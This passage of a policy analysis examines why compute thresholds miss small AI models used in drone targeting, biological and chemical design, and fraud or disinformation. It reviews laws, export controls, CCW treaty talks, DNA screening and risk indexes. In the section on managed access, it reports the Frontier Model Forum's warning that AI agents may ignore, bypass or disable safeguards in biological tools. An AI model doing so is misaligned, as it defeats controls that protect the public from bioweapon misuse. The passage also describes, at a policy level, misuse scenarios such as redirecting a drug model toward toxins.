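Either cause alone would leave the detector unregulated. If the EU cut its threshold a millionfold to 10^19, the detector would be above it, but an army's targeting system would still be exempt. The new threshold would also cover any student who trained an ordinary detector on a gaming computer for a few weeks. If the EU repealed the exemption but kept its current threshold, that threshold would still be 700,000 times too high to cover the detector. After a repeal, a use-based rule could cover it, but only if legislators added targeting to the Act's list of high-risk uses.

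EU countries are unlikely to let a civilian regulator inspect their weapons, and they have sensible reasons. The regulator would need secret information and military expertise, and its rules would bind European armies but not their enemies. Relying on international law instead, as the recital proposes, is reasonable only if that law contains effective rules.

### Weapons reviews and the Pentagon's directive

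Humanitarian law already applies to every weapon, with or without AI. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Gupta and Reddie favour this approach because a review considers the weapon's physical design, effects, foreseeable use and surroundings. A drone with a 26-million-parameter model therefore gets the same examination as one that depends on a data centre.

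In practice each government reviews its own weapons, usually in secret, and can reach the answer it wants. The United States hasn't joined Additional Protocol I but conducts reviews under its own policy, while armed groups don't conduct reviews.

Software also makes it harder to decide when to carry out legal reviews. A lawyer can review a new shell once because later shells should behave the same way, but a developer can retrain a detector every week, and each version may make different mistakes. Chatham House counts the ability to test and change such systems directly on the battlefield among Ukraine's advantages. A full legal review of every update would remove much of that advantage, so an army at war has a strong reason to review the first version and trust the rest. A better rule might require a new review whenever an update adds a kind of target or lets the weapon operate in a new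 kind of place.

The main American policy is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, revised in January 2023. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before deployment. The department must also test in realistic conditions that the weapons work as intended.

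The directive doesn't ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each attack. Weapons that engage only targets an operator has selected count as semi-autonomous and don't need the senior review. Much of the drone guidance used in Ukraine would probably fall into this category. The deputy secretary can waive the review in urgent cases, and a future secretary can rewrite the directive without asking Congress. It is still one of the few public rules that apply to this kind of software whatever its size, and other governments could copy its testing requirement without a treaty.

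### What export controls can stop

Governments control exports of finished weapons, and usually of software designed specially for them, but have much less control over the civilian parts. *Double-edged tech*, a brief from the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, describes the rules as of about 2024. The Wassenaar Arrangement, through which 42 countries coordinate controls on goods with both civilian and military uses, covered some software but left out whatever was "generally available to the public". The EU's dual-use regulation did the same. A free object detector like YOLOv8m appears to fit that exception, even though someone could adapt it for a weapon.

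American chip controls were designed for much larger machines than those needed to train a detector. When the Commerce Department restricted chip sales to China in October 2022, it said it wanted to slow the modernisation of China's military, but it defined the restricted chips by their total processing power and the speed of their connections. Those limits may hinder an army that wants to train its own large language model or run thousands of simulations. They do little to stop it training a detector, since a chip with a tenth of an H100's useful speed could train the one in the example in four days.

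Extending the controls to small chips would be expensive and might fail anyway. Delivery robots, factory cameras and farm machines use the same kind of computer as a drone, so tracking these chips as Scher and colleagues propose to track H100s would mean registering a great many ordinary machines. Ukraine reported finding a Jetson Orin in the V2U, which suggests that small chips reach a sanctioned country even after the manufacturer has stopped selling there, probably through resellers.

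Drone controls have a similar gap. The Missile Technology Control Regime, an agreement among 35 countries, concentrates on missiles and drones that can fly at least 300 kilometres, many times the range of a typical small attack drone. Controls on explosives, detonators and complete armed drones have a better chance of keeping these weapons from armed groups, since few civilians have a legitimate need for such items. These controls don't help against a state that makes its own weapons.

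### The Geneva conference of November 2026

The main attempt at new international rules is taking place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which states adopted in 1980 to restrict weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. Its protocols, the most recent adopted in 2003, cover weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. States began discussing autonomous weapons under the convention more than a decade ago.

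On 4 September 2026 a group of government experts on autonomous weapons adopted a final report by consensus after three years of work, according to a UN transcript. The report contained elements of a possible agreement but didn't settle whether the agreement would be binding. Under an earlier draft, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025*, states would refrain from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that can't comply with humanitarian law. They could keep only as many as they needed for training and developing countermeasures, and would have to destroy these when they no longer needed them. The draft also called for human judgement and control appropriate to the context.

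None of these provisions depends on compute, and the duty not to manufacture would apply before anyone uses the weapon. But the test in the draft may exclude very few weapons. Almost any anti-tank drone could comply with the law in an empty desert, so a state could claim that its weapon is lawful and promise to use it carefully. The phrase about judgement and control is also open to interpretation. According to a UN transcript, Türkiye, where STM makes the Kargu-2, said the references to control created no new legal standard and didn't require constant human control. It also said the group's work should not become the basis for a binding agreement.

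Support for action was nevertheless broad. On 29 October the disarmament committee of the UN General Assembly voted 163 to 5, with nine abstentions, for the CCW to begin negotiating an instrument. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against, according to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026). Its publisher, Lex International, campaigns for a treaty, but the vote is a matter of record.

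Fewer countries had committed themselves to binding rules than the 163 that voted for an "instrument", a word that can also cover a voluntary document. In August the campaign Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted over 70 states that were ready to negotiate from the experts' text. During the conference it counted 98 that supported a legally binding agreement (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). Reuters gave a similar figure of about 100 (Farge, 2026, *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028*).

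Before the conference, Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted 25 days of negotiation and a draft protocol in 2027. Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was due to chair the relevant committee, proposed 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028, with a draft protocol by the end of that period. The United States and Russia had said they preferred open-ended discussions and voluntary guidelines.

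At the conference in Geneva from 16 to 21 November, states agreed to spend two more years developing an instrument on autonomous weapons, but did not commit to making it binding. The final mandate used the word "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The expert group will recommend the instrument's legal form, and a binding protocol is still possible, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

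By several accounts, Russia did the most to obstruct the talks. Farge reports that Russia's procedural objections forced some formal meetings to be cancelled. The United States and Israel also opposed binding rules. Ukraine was among the countries that supported a protocol or were willing to accept one, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), which is based on reporting by *The Guardian*. So at least one country that relies heavily on AI-guided drones doesn't regard a protocol as incompatible with its defence.

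Julien Thöni, the Swiss diplomat who chaired the conference, and Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a significant achievement. The UN secretary-general had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted that states had failed to agree a clear mandate to negotiate one. It wants a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that target people directly, with restrictions on the rest. Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate". It wants a similar ban that also covers weapons people can't meaningfully control.

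The mandate is better than a collapse of the talks, but it does not resolve the main question. The CCW works by consensus among 128 parties, so Russia or the United States can block a protocol in 2028 as easily as in 2026. This veto is strange because a CCW protocol binds only the states that join it, so the opponents could let others adopt one and stay out. They presumably expect that a protocol would still damage the reputation of anyone who uses the weapons and might make allies reluctant to help.

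Supporters could negotiate elsewhere, as other governments did for the treaties on landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. That would be faster and could produce a stronger text. But the United States and Russia stayed out of both treaties, and five European countries gave notice in 2025 that they would leave the landmine treaty because of the threat from Russia. A ban without the main military powers could still limit exports and discourage smaller armies, but it wouldn't restrain the countries with the most to spend on these weapons.

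### Why software limits are hard to inspect

Even a treaty that everyone joined would be hard to verify. Inspectors can count and measure missiles, but they would struggle to tell a drone that waits for a pilot's approval from one that attacks by itself. The two can have the same airframe, camera and chip, and may differ only in a setting or a short piece of code. An army could show inspectors the first version and load the second an hour later.

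The same problem affects a ban on targeting people. COCO's 80 categories include people, cars, trucks and boats, so a detector trained on it recognises all four. The restriction to vehicles would be a rule in the surrounding software about which labels count as targets. Removing it wouldn't require another training run, let alone one large enough to cross a compute threshold.

Inspectors could ask for the code and the trained parameters, but states would have good reason to refuse, because an enemy who obtained them could copy the detector or look for patterns that fool it. Even full access would show only what was on the inspected drone that day. Wreckage is also limited evidence. The V2U's chip shows that the drone had the hardware to run a detector, but in the Libyan case the investigators couldn't establish from their evidence whether a machine or a person had chosen the target.

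Records could help more than inspections. A treaty might require each weapon to keep a protected log of who activated it, what the operator saw and when anyone approved the attack. Investigators could demand the log after a suspicious strike. But the army would still own the log, and many small drones destroy themselves when they hit, along with any log on board. A log stored with the operator would survive, but it couldn't record decisions the drone made after losing contact.

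Limits on where and how armies use autonomous weapons are somewhat easier to check. A rule could prohibit autonomous attacks in towns, and witnesses and satellite pictures can show whether a strike happened in one. If a drone changes course to hit a moving person while heavy jamming blocks every known control frequency, that suggests the drone was steering itself, though it doesn't show whether a person picked the target.

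A rule can have some value without inspections. The CCW's 1995 protocol on blinding lasers has no system for verifying compliance, and those lasers haven't become a common weapon. But armies could give them up without losing much. It would be harder to give up drones that keep flying towards their target after jamming cuts the link to the operator, because in Ukraine they may be the only drones that get through.

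## Biological and chemical models trained with little compute

The developers of biological and chemical models are mostly looking for medicines, whereas an army builds a targeting system as a weapon and a lawyer can review it as one. These developers often publish their models, and if harm follows, it will probably come from a stranger. Any control has to hinder that person without hindering the medical research.

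In *How the UK Government should address the misuse risk*, Smith, Rose and colleagues describe AI-enabled biological tools as narrow but highly capable and trained on biological data. Those that predict or design molecules are often called biological design tools. Nearly all proteins are chains built from the same twenty amino acids. A protein model learns which amino acids tend to go together, as a language model does with words, and can then propose a new chain or predict what a given chain will do. Its output is a sequence or a score, which means little to someone without training in biology.

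The two kinds of model therefore raise different worries. A language model might explain a known procedure to a beginner, while a design tool might help an expert make something that doesn't exist in nature. The difference is shrinking, because language models can now operate design tools for their users.

### How much compute they use

Biological models are small partly because good data are scarce. According to Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives*, the main public database of experimentally determined protein structures had about 213,000 entries in early 2024 and was growing by 6.5 per cent a year. Protein sequences are much more plentiful, at around 7 billion, so models that learn from sequences are larger. Epoch AI puts the training compute of the leading sequence models at about ten times that of specialised protein models such as AlphaFold.

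The largest AI companies also have the money to train much bigger biological models. They regularly train other models with ten or a hundred times as much compute as biological models use.

| Model | Year | Training compute | H100s running for 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 (DeepMind) | 2020 | Below 10^23 FLOP | Under 30 |
| ESM2-15B (Meta) | 2022 | At least 10^22 FLOP | 3 or more |
| xTrimoPGLM-100B (BioMap and Tsinghua University) | 2023 | 6 × 10^23 FLOP | About 170 |
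| ESM3 (EvolutionaryScale) | 2024 | 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP | About 310 |
| Evo 2 (Arc Institute and others) | 2025 | 2.25 × 10^24 FLOP | About 650 |

ESM3's developer reported its compute figure. The Evo 2 figure comes from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan*. It roughly matches the standard formula, which gives 2.2 × 10^24 operations for 40 billion parameters and 9.3 trillion units of DNA. The guide calls Evo 2 double the size of ESM3, which is right for compute but not for parameters, since ESM3 has 98 billion and Evo 2 has 40 billion.

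At the rental price used earlier, Evo 2 would have cost about $2.8 million to train and ESM3 about $1.3 million. Both models are well below the EU's compute threshold, but the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would ban them unless its technical body exempted them.

Epoch AI found that the compute used for biological sequence models grew eight- to tenfold a year over the six years to early 2024. If the largest models had kept that pace after xTrimoPGLM in mid-2023, one of them would have passed 10^25 operations by early 2025. Evo 2, which the Johns Hopkins guide calls the largest, used less than a quarter of that. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but this comparison does not suggest that the general thresholds will soon cover biology.

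### Was a separate line at 10^23 a good idea?

The revoked Executive Order 14110 required any developer who used more than 10^23 operations to train a model on "primarily biological sequence data" to report its security measures and safety tests to the federal government. When Epoch AI examined nearly a hundred such models in early 2024, it found only one above this threshold, xTrimoPGLM-100B. More than a dozen others were within a factor of ten of it.

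So the rule imposed very little on biologists, and it would now single out models that deserve attention. The Johns Hopkins guide argues that a very small number of biological models may pose risks comparable to those of frontier systems, and that the US government should evaluate them. Now that the order is no longer in force, the American state thresholds don't reach ESM3 and Evo 2, which were trained with at most one-fortieth of the compute those thresholds specify.

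But the wording left a gap for models trained only partly on biological data. Galactica-120B, a language model from Meta, took more than 10^23 operations to train and its data included protein databases, but it was probably exempt because most of its training text was not biological. Epoch AI points out that a general model trained with 10^25 operations could train on every known protein sequence and still be exempt. At roughly 300 amino acids each, 7 billion proteins come to about 2 trillion tokens, a fifth of the 10 trillion that such a model might be trained on. A rule that counted only the operations used to train on biological data would close this gap but require more bookkeeping.

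The weak connection between compute and danger is harder to fix. Evo 2's developers left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of its training data. An official who saw only the operation count could not have distinguished Evo 2 from a model with the same architecture and compute that was trained on those viruses too. Lowering the threshold to 10^22 operations would bring in ESM2-15B and several other widely used research models, but could still miss a specialised tool that predicts one worrying property of a virus.

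A separate compute threshold is therefore a reasonable first filter for the few large, general models of biology. An official would learn more by asking the developer what is in the training data than by checking how much compute the training run used.

### A drug-discovery model that looked for poisons

The order's biological threshold didn't apply to chemistry, because a small molecule isn't a biological sequence. In 2022 Fabio Urbina and colleagues described an experiment they had done for a Swiss conference on new technology and weapons treaties. They worked for a small American company that used AI to look for medicines. When they changed their model to favour toxicity instead of penalising it, it generated thousands of harmful candidate molecules within hours, on modest hardware.

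The researchers, like the ten-person firm described earlier, had trained their model for medicine. The experiment is good evidence that such a model can be used to design toxic molecules with little extra effort. It is much weaker evidence that the model could help someone make a weapon, because nobody made or tested any of the molecules. A model can wrongly predict that a molecule is toxic, and many molecules that look plausible are unstable or impossible to make.

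Someone who wanted to use such a prediction would still need the materials, equipment and skill to make the substance without being poisoned or caught. They would also have to make enough of it and deliver it, and a drug-discovery model solves neither problem. Governments control some of the ingredients through the Chemical Weapons Convention and export rules. Those controls rely partly on lists, which won't include a newly designed molecule. The convention's basic prohibition is wider and covers any toxic chemical that somebody intends to use as a weapon.

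Judging by past attempts, these obstacles are serious but can be overcome. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, premises and trained scientists in the 1990s. Its attempts at biological weapons failed, but its chemical attacks killed about twenty people.

Biological designs are also unreliable. According to a summary of the US National Academies' report *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), biological models had limited accuracy in predicting how a pathogen causes disease. Later that year, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford used the Evo models to design complete genomes for viruses that infect only bacteria. They tested about 300 designs in the laboratory, and 16 worked. This was an advance on what such models had done before, but it required experts and a laboratory.

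### How assessors rated the tools

The most systematic assessment so far is the Global Risk Index, which RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, published in September 2025. *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026) explains how it works. The assessors found 1,131 tools and sorted them into eight categories, such as protein engineering, vaccine design and the prediction of a pathogen's properties. They then studied 57 of the most advanced tools more closely.

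They scored each of the 57 on its capabilities that would be relevant to misuse, and on its maturity and availability, meaning roughly how well it works and how easily a stranger could get it. A composite score then put each tool in one of three groups:

| Rating | Tools | Share of the 57 |
|---|---|---|
| Red: action recommended | 13 | 23% |
| Amber: consider action case by case | 15 | 26% |
| No immediate action | 29 | 51% |

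RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* reports that several Red tools had capabilities such as predicting mutations that might let a pandemic pathogen escape people's immunity. Such predictions also help vaccine makers prepare for new variants, so a high rating doesn't mean a tool should be withdrawn. More than 60 per cent of the Red tools were open source.

The share of Red tools is a poor guide to biological AI as a whole, because the assessors deliberately picked advanced tools. The ratings are also expert judgements, which nobody tested by trying to misuse the tools. Zakaria's first recommendations include testing the highest-priority tools in greater depth.

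The index shows how hard it would be to regulate these tools at their source. The 1,131 tools came from 76 countries and the 57 finalists from 24. Most of the finalists had appeared in the 18 months before the research, so a fixed list would soon be out of date. RAND is therefore building a successor, the Risk Index Observatory, to search for new tools automatically and rate them as they appear. It will publish summaries and share the detailed assessments only with trusted governments. Developers will also get a calculator to estimate a tool's risk before they release it.

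### Can a language model turn a novice into a virologist?

A good design is of little use to someone who can't do the laboratory work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models help novices do that work. They recruited 153 people around Boston with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them 39 four-hour laboratory sessions in the summer of 2025. The participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the process of building a virus from a known genetic sequence. The experiment used a harmless virus employed in gene therapy.

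The researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to a group that could use the internet but no AI, and 77 to a group that could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety classifiers switched off. The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks.

| Result | With language models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the three central tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
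| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |

The groups in the first row differ by one person. In the second row, the group with AI did better, but the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (P = 0.059). The AI group also grew its cells successfully about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues tracked 22 intermediate steps across the four tasks after the introductory one, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of the AI group than of the other group reached the step.

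Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely (95 per cent interval 0.74 to 2.62). They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result. It still makes a very large effect unlikely for this kind of novice with these models.

The participants' views fit that modest estimate. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, and participants with AI access found it less helpful in the eighth week than in the second. The models often gave wrong sequences and reagents for one of the harder tasks, and novices had no way to recognize these errors.

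The trial can't show that language models gave no help. The researchers designed it expecting 18.8 per cent of the internet group and 40.4 per cent of the AI group to finish. At the lower completion rates observed, it had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. A new trial would need about 250 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 6.6 to 13.2 per cent.

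The conditions also differed from those a criminal would face. Participants had a working laboratory and a stock of materials, which made the job easier, but they couldn't study at home or ask anybody for help, which made it harder. The models are now well over a year old. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst case.

The trial didn't involve biological design tools either. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, cites a June 2026 RAND assessment in which AI agents could already choose and run several such tools at a basic level. That might matter more to a trained biologist who programs poorly than to the novices in Boston. The Forum helped pay for the trial and had a seat on its advisory board, though the funders had no authority over the trial's design.

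The next trial should therefore use current models with access to design tools, and include biologists as well as beginners. If the AI group again did no better, that would be a strong reason to fund other protections before placing further limits on language models. If it did much better, controls on laboratory materials would become more urgent.

### Screening orders for DNA

Most laboratories buy synthetic DNA from specialist companies. A company that screens its orders compares each sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If it finds a match, it checks who the customer is and what the DNA is for before deciding whether to fill the order. Screening works the same way whether the customer used a large AI model, a small one or a textbook, so it needs no compute threshold.

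Until recently, American companies screened only if they chose to. Jason Gammack, who runs a DNA company, calls this "largely an honor system". Gammack explains in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that screening costs money and delays some orders, and that a competitor that skips it may win the customer.

On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a policy on screening orders for synthetic DNA and RNA. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, published by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that has long campaigned for screening, describes the terms. Anyone who receives federal money for life-science research will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA from certified suppliers. These suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA), verify their customers, report flagged orders and keep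 records for at least eight years. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will set the standards and test the screening software. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding at once and be barred from receiving more for up to five years.

The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA in a customer's laboratory. New ones must not run any job that verified screening software hasn't authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

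Its biggest weakness is that it binds only people with federal grants. A private company or an individual can still buy from a supplier that doesn't screen. Suppliers that want federally funded customers may find it simpler to screen everyone, but NTI notes that nothing requires them to. A supplier with only private customers has little reason to screen.

*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) relays in Chinese a report from the journal *Science* in which several scientists described further gaps. Kevin Esvelt of MIT welcomed the policy but worried about people spreading short orders across several suppliers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that the policy does not cover the many benchtop machines already in use, and that scientists can alter DNA without ordering it. Drew Endy of Stanford called the change from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted whether NIST would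 get the money to do so much work so quickly.

Screening against a database of known threats works less well when an AI model has redesigned a sequence to look different while keeping its function. The Frontier Model Forum reports that upgraded software can detect some redesigned and divided sequences, but expects screening to need constant revision. The direct reports to federal authorities that the new policy requires could also help connect suspicious orders placed with different suppliers.

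Congress could extend the rules to everyone. National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026) reports that Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act in January 2026. The bill, co-sponsored by Senator Amy Klobuchar, would direct the Department of Commerce to require screening of orders and customers. NTI wants Congress to merge it with House bill H.R. 10197 and pass the result early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027. California legislators also considered a state version.

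Mandatory screening has unusually broad support. The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists* reports that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a June 2026 open letter in favour of it. Large DNA companies such as Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies endorse the Senate bill, according to Senator Tom Cotton. Both groups have something to gain, since the AI companies would bear none of the cost and the DNA companies already screen while some of their competitors don't. These interests make a law easier to pass and don't mean that either group is wrong.

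Europe has no comparable rule in force that covers every buyer. The British government published voluntary screening guidance for suppliers in October 2024. The European Commission proposed binding duties for suppliers in its draft Biotech Act of December 2025, which has no legal force until the European Parliament and the member states adopt it.

A national rule does not bind foreign suppliers. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* puts about 34 per cent of the world's DNA synthesis providers in China and suggests adding screening to the talks between the two governments. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, sees a quicker route, because foreign companies might adopt American standards to keep access to American customers. The November policy covers only customers with federal grants, so this incentive would be much stronger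 under a law that covered the whole market.

Even a complete system for screening DNA orders would not protect against toxic chemicals, because making them doesn't require ordering DNA. It would still be the best-supported control in biology, because it applies when a design has to be made into a physical object and places almost no burden on ordinary researchers.

### Keeping dangerous data out of models

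Another approach is to control what a model learns. The developers of Evo 2 excluded some viruses from its training data, and a government could require other developers to do the same. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) reports that RAND recommended nine measures in August, including the protection of biological datasets.

Much of the relevant data, however, has been public for years and widely copied. If a developer publishes a model's weights, users may also be able to undo the exclusion. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* reports that users of the first Evo model were able to restore what its developers had left out. Excluding data also hinders vaccine researchers.

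The best reply is to control only data that don't exist yet. Experiments that measure how particular changes affect a dangerous virus are slow and expensive, so a funder could require laboratories to keep the most sensitive new results in a secure archive and let approved researchers train models there. This wouldn't affect most biological data. But someone would have to decide which results to restrict before anyone knows what a future model could learn from them. Scientists in countries without an approved institution could also lose access to data they need.

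### Deciding who may use the tools

With managed access, a developer keeps a tool on its own servers and decides who can use it. NTI's *Safeguarding Against Global Catastrophe* outlines a framework consisting of a risk level for each tool, different degrees of access, and ways to verify that users are legitimate. A harmless tool could stay open to all, while users of a riskier one might have to prove that they work for a recognised laboratory. The developer could also keep logs and withdraw access from anyone who misused the tool.

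ESM3's largest version is closed and commercial, so its owner could do this today. At least eight of the 13 Red tools in the Global Risk Index were open source, so it is too late to do this for their current versions.

Managed access could still apply to the next version of a tool, which users will usually prefer if it works much better. It need not affect many people, since half of even the advanced tools in the index needed no action. But many developers are small university groups without the staff to check users or run a secure server for years. A government that wants them to manage access will probably have to pay for shared servers.

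Developers could instead build safeguards into the software and let everyone download it. The Frontier Model Forum cites experiments suggesting that this won't be enough, because an AI agent may ignore, bypass or disable the safeguards. It warns that agents might also be able to reproduce some functions of a restricted tool from published papers and open software. The Forum therefore also recommends safeguards in the agent, such as logs and human review for high-risk work, but these depend on a company hosting the agent.

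## Fraud, influence operations and cyberattacks run on ordinary hardware

Someone who designs a poison or a virus with AI still has to make it, and the most useful controls apply at that step. Fraud has no such step, because an email written by a language model is ready to send. *Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026) argues that models small enough for a home computer can already do much of this work, and that rules based on compute leave the public exposed to it.

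Puri, a researcher at RAND, counts a model as small if it has fewer than 30 billion parameters. Developers can compress each parameter to half a byte, usually with some loss of quality, so even a model at that limit takes up about 15 gigabytes and fits on a good gaming graphics card.

### How fast small models have improved

Puri collected scores for over 5,000 open models from Hugging Face's public leaderboard. Each score is an average over six tests of skills such as following instructions, reasoning and mathematics. For each date, Puri took the models above a given score and found the size that a quarter of them fell below. For a score of 35 per cent, that size shrank about tenfold in a year. A score of 35 per cent is better than it sounds, because the best model on the leaderboard averaged only 52 per cent.

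The tenfold fall is in model size. Training compute may have fallen by much less, because developers can train a small model on more text. The trend therefore mainly affects who can run a capable model.

Puri admits that some developers have probably tuned their models to do well on these public tests. The decline in size appeared on each of the six tests, so no single flawed test explains it, but developers could have tuned a model for all six.

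### Four campaigns on a few old chips

Puri then estimated how much computing power four kinds of harmful campaign would need, using a real example of each to set the scale:

- **Phishing**, in which criminals send deceptive messages to obtain money or passwords. In 2015 the American company Ubiquiti lost over $46 million to people who impersonated its employees. Puri assumed about ten emails to each of 1,000 staff.
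- **Disinformation.** A network of 13,000 automated Twitter accounts posted about 65,000 messages around Britain's referendum on leaving the EU.
- **Deepfakes**, which are realistic fake pictures, sound or video. The 2019 app DeepNude turned photographs of clothed people into fake nudes, which criminals can use for blackmail. Puri assumed about 100,000 images.
- **Voice cloning.** Fraudsters copy a relative's voice and ask for money. Puri simulated a live call, in which the software has to reply within a second or two.

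To get the estimates, Puri ran small models on a V100, an Nvidia data-centre chip from 2017, and measured the computation needed for each text, image or speech clip. The simulation then varied model size, message length and the time available. Puri widened the ranges tenfold in both directions to allow for anything the simulation left out.

A single V100 or an Apple M2 Ultra, a desktop chip, could meet most of the estimates, and US export controls covered neither. Ten V100s exceeded the upper estimate for every campaign and cost a few thousand dollars second-hand. By Nvidia's ratings, ten V100s are only slightly faster than one H100, so even the draft treaty's limit of 16 H100s would not restrict them.

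This is strong evidence that the hardware is cheap but weaker evidence that the campaigns would succeed, because Puri measured how fast the models ran and didn't test their output on victims. Puri concedes that nobody has fully proved that models under 30 billion parameters can carry out all four campaigns. The phishing estimate also assumes that the attacker already has access to the company's email accounts, and getting that access may be the hardest part.

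The Ubiquiti fraud and the Twitter network happened before language models could write such messages well, so neither needed AI to write them. AI might let a gang do the same work with fewer people or in more languages, but the simulation doesn't estimate how much more harm that would cause. No one knows whether the Twitter network changed many votes.

### Why no threshold can separate fraud from ordinary work

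Governments could respond by lowering their compute limits. To see what else a lower limit would catch, Puri estimated the compute for five ordinary uses of AI in business and research, and reported that each needed more than any of the harmful campaigns.

The paper's own figures show an overlap instead. The two campaign ranges in the table below follow from Puri's assumptions about message count, message length and model size, at two operations per parameter for each token, and exclude the extra tenfold margins. The email-screening figure corrects an error in the paper, since 1,000 employees who each get 100 emails of 100 tokens receive 10 million tokens in total, not 800,000.

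| Use | Total compute |
|---|---|
| Transcribing a day of calls at a 20-person call centre | 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP |
| **Phishing campaign, 2,500 to 25,000 emails** | 10^15 to 7.5 × 10^17 FLOP |
| Screening a 1,000-person company's email for phishing | About 10^16 FLOP |
| **Disinformation campaign, 50,000 to 100,000 posts** | 10^16 to 6 × 10^17 FLOP |
| Recognising objects during four hours of automated driving | 10^16 to 10^17 FLOP |
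| Predicting the structures of 559 proteins | 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP |
| Training a system that recommends advertisements | 10^18 to 10^19 FLOP |

Puri's argument requires only that harmful and legitimate uses overlap in the compute they need. A limit at 10^18 operations would miss both campaigns. A limit at 10^16 would still miss the smaller phishing campaigns, and it would restrict self-driving cars and biologists. It could also restrict the software that protects a company from phishing. Because the fraudster and the biologist use similar amounts of compute, no compute threshold can separate them.

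The thresholds in existing laws, which count training operations, are also far above these amounts. The largest disinformation estimate in the table is about 17 million times smaller than the EU's threshold. At the useful speed assumed earlier, one H100 would finish the computation for that campaign in 25 minutes. Generating text usually uses less of a chip's capacity than training does, but even at a tenth of that speed the work would take about four hours.

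Puri accepts that compute limits would stop some threats from reaching a huge scale, such as swarms of drones or mass surveillance, but this is a weak argument for using them against disinformation. A campaign a thousand times as large as the biggest in the table would take ten H100s about 17 days, even at the slower speed. It would also need 20 million accounts if each posted as often as in the original campaign, and a social media company is much more likely to notice those accounts than a regulator is to notice ten chips.

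### Can small models persuade or fool people?

The best evidence on persuasion comes from *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). In the study, 76,977 British adults each talked with one of 19 models, which tried to change their minds on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement on a scale of 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

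Llama 3.1 8B, which Meta trained with about 7.5 × 10^23 operations, moved opinions by about 6 points compared with a control group. With extra help, it moved them by about 9 points, matching or beating an August 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, which took an estimated fifty times as much compute to train.

The extra help came from a second model, which picked the reply most likely to persuade from a dozen or more options at each turn. That model was a version of GPT-4o adapted with data from 56,283 conversations, so the small model needed a large one, hosted by OpenAI, to do so well. Someone working entirely offline would have to replace GPT-4o with an open model, and the experiment doesn't show how well that would work.

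Larger models were still more persuasive, by about 1.6 points on average for each tenfold increase in training compute. But two versions of GPT-4o that were probably the same size differed by 3.5 points, so post-training can matter more than a hundredfold increase in compute. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

These results probably overstate what a network of fake accounts could do. Conversations were 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word written message, and the Twitter network mostly posted short messages. Participants were also paid to take part, whereas people online can ignore a stranger. After a month, 36 to 42 per cent of the original effect of talking with GPT-4o remained. However, *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) criticises most research in this field for testing only a few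 outdated models, and newer ones may persuade better.

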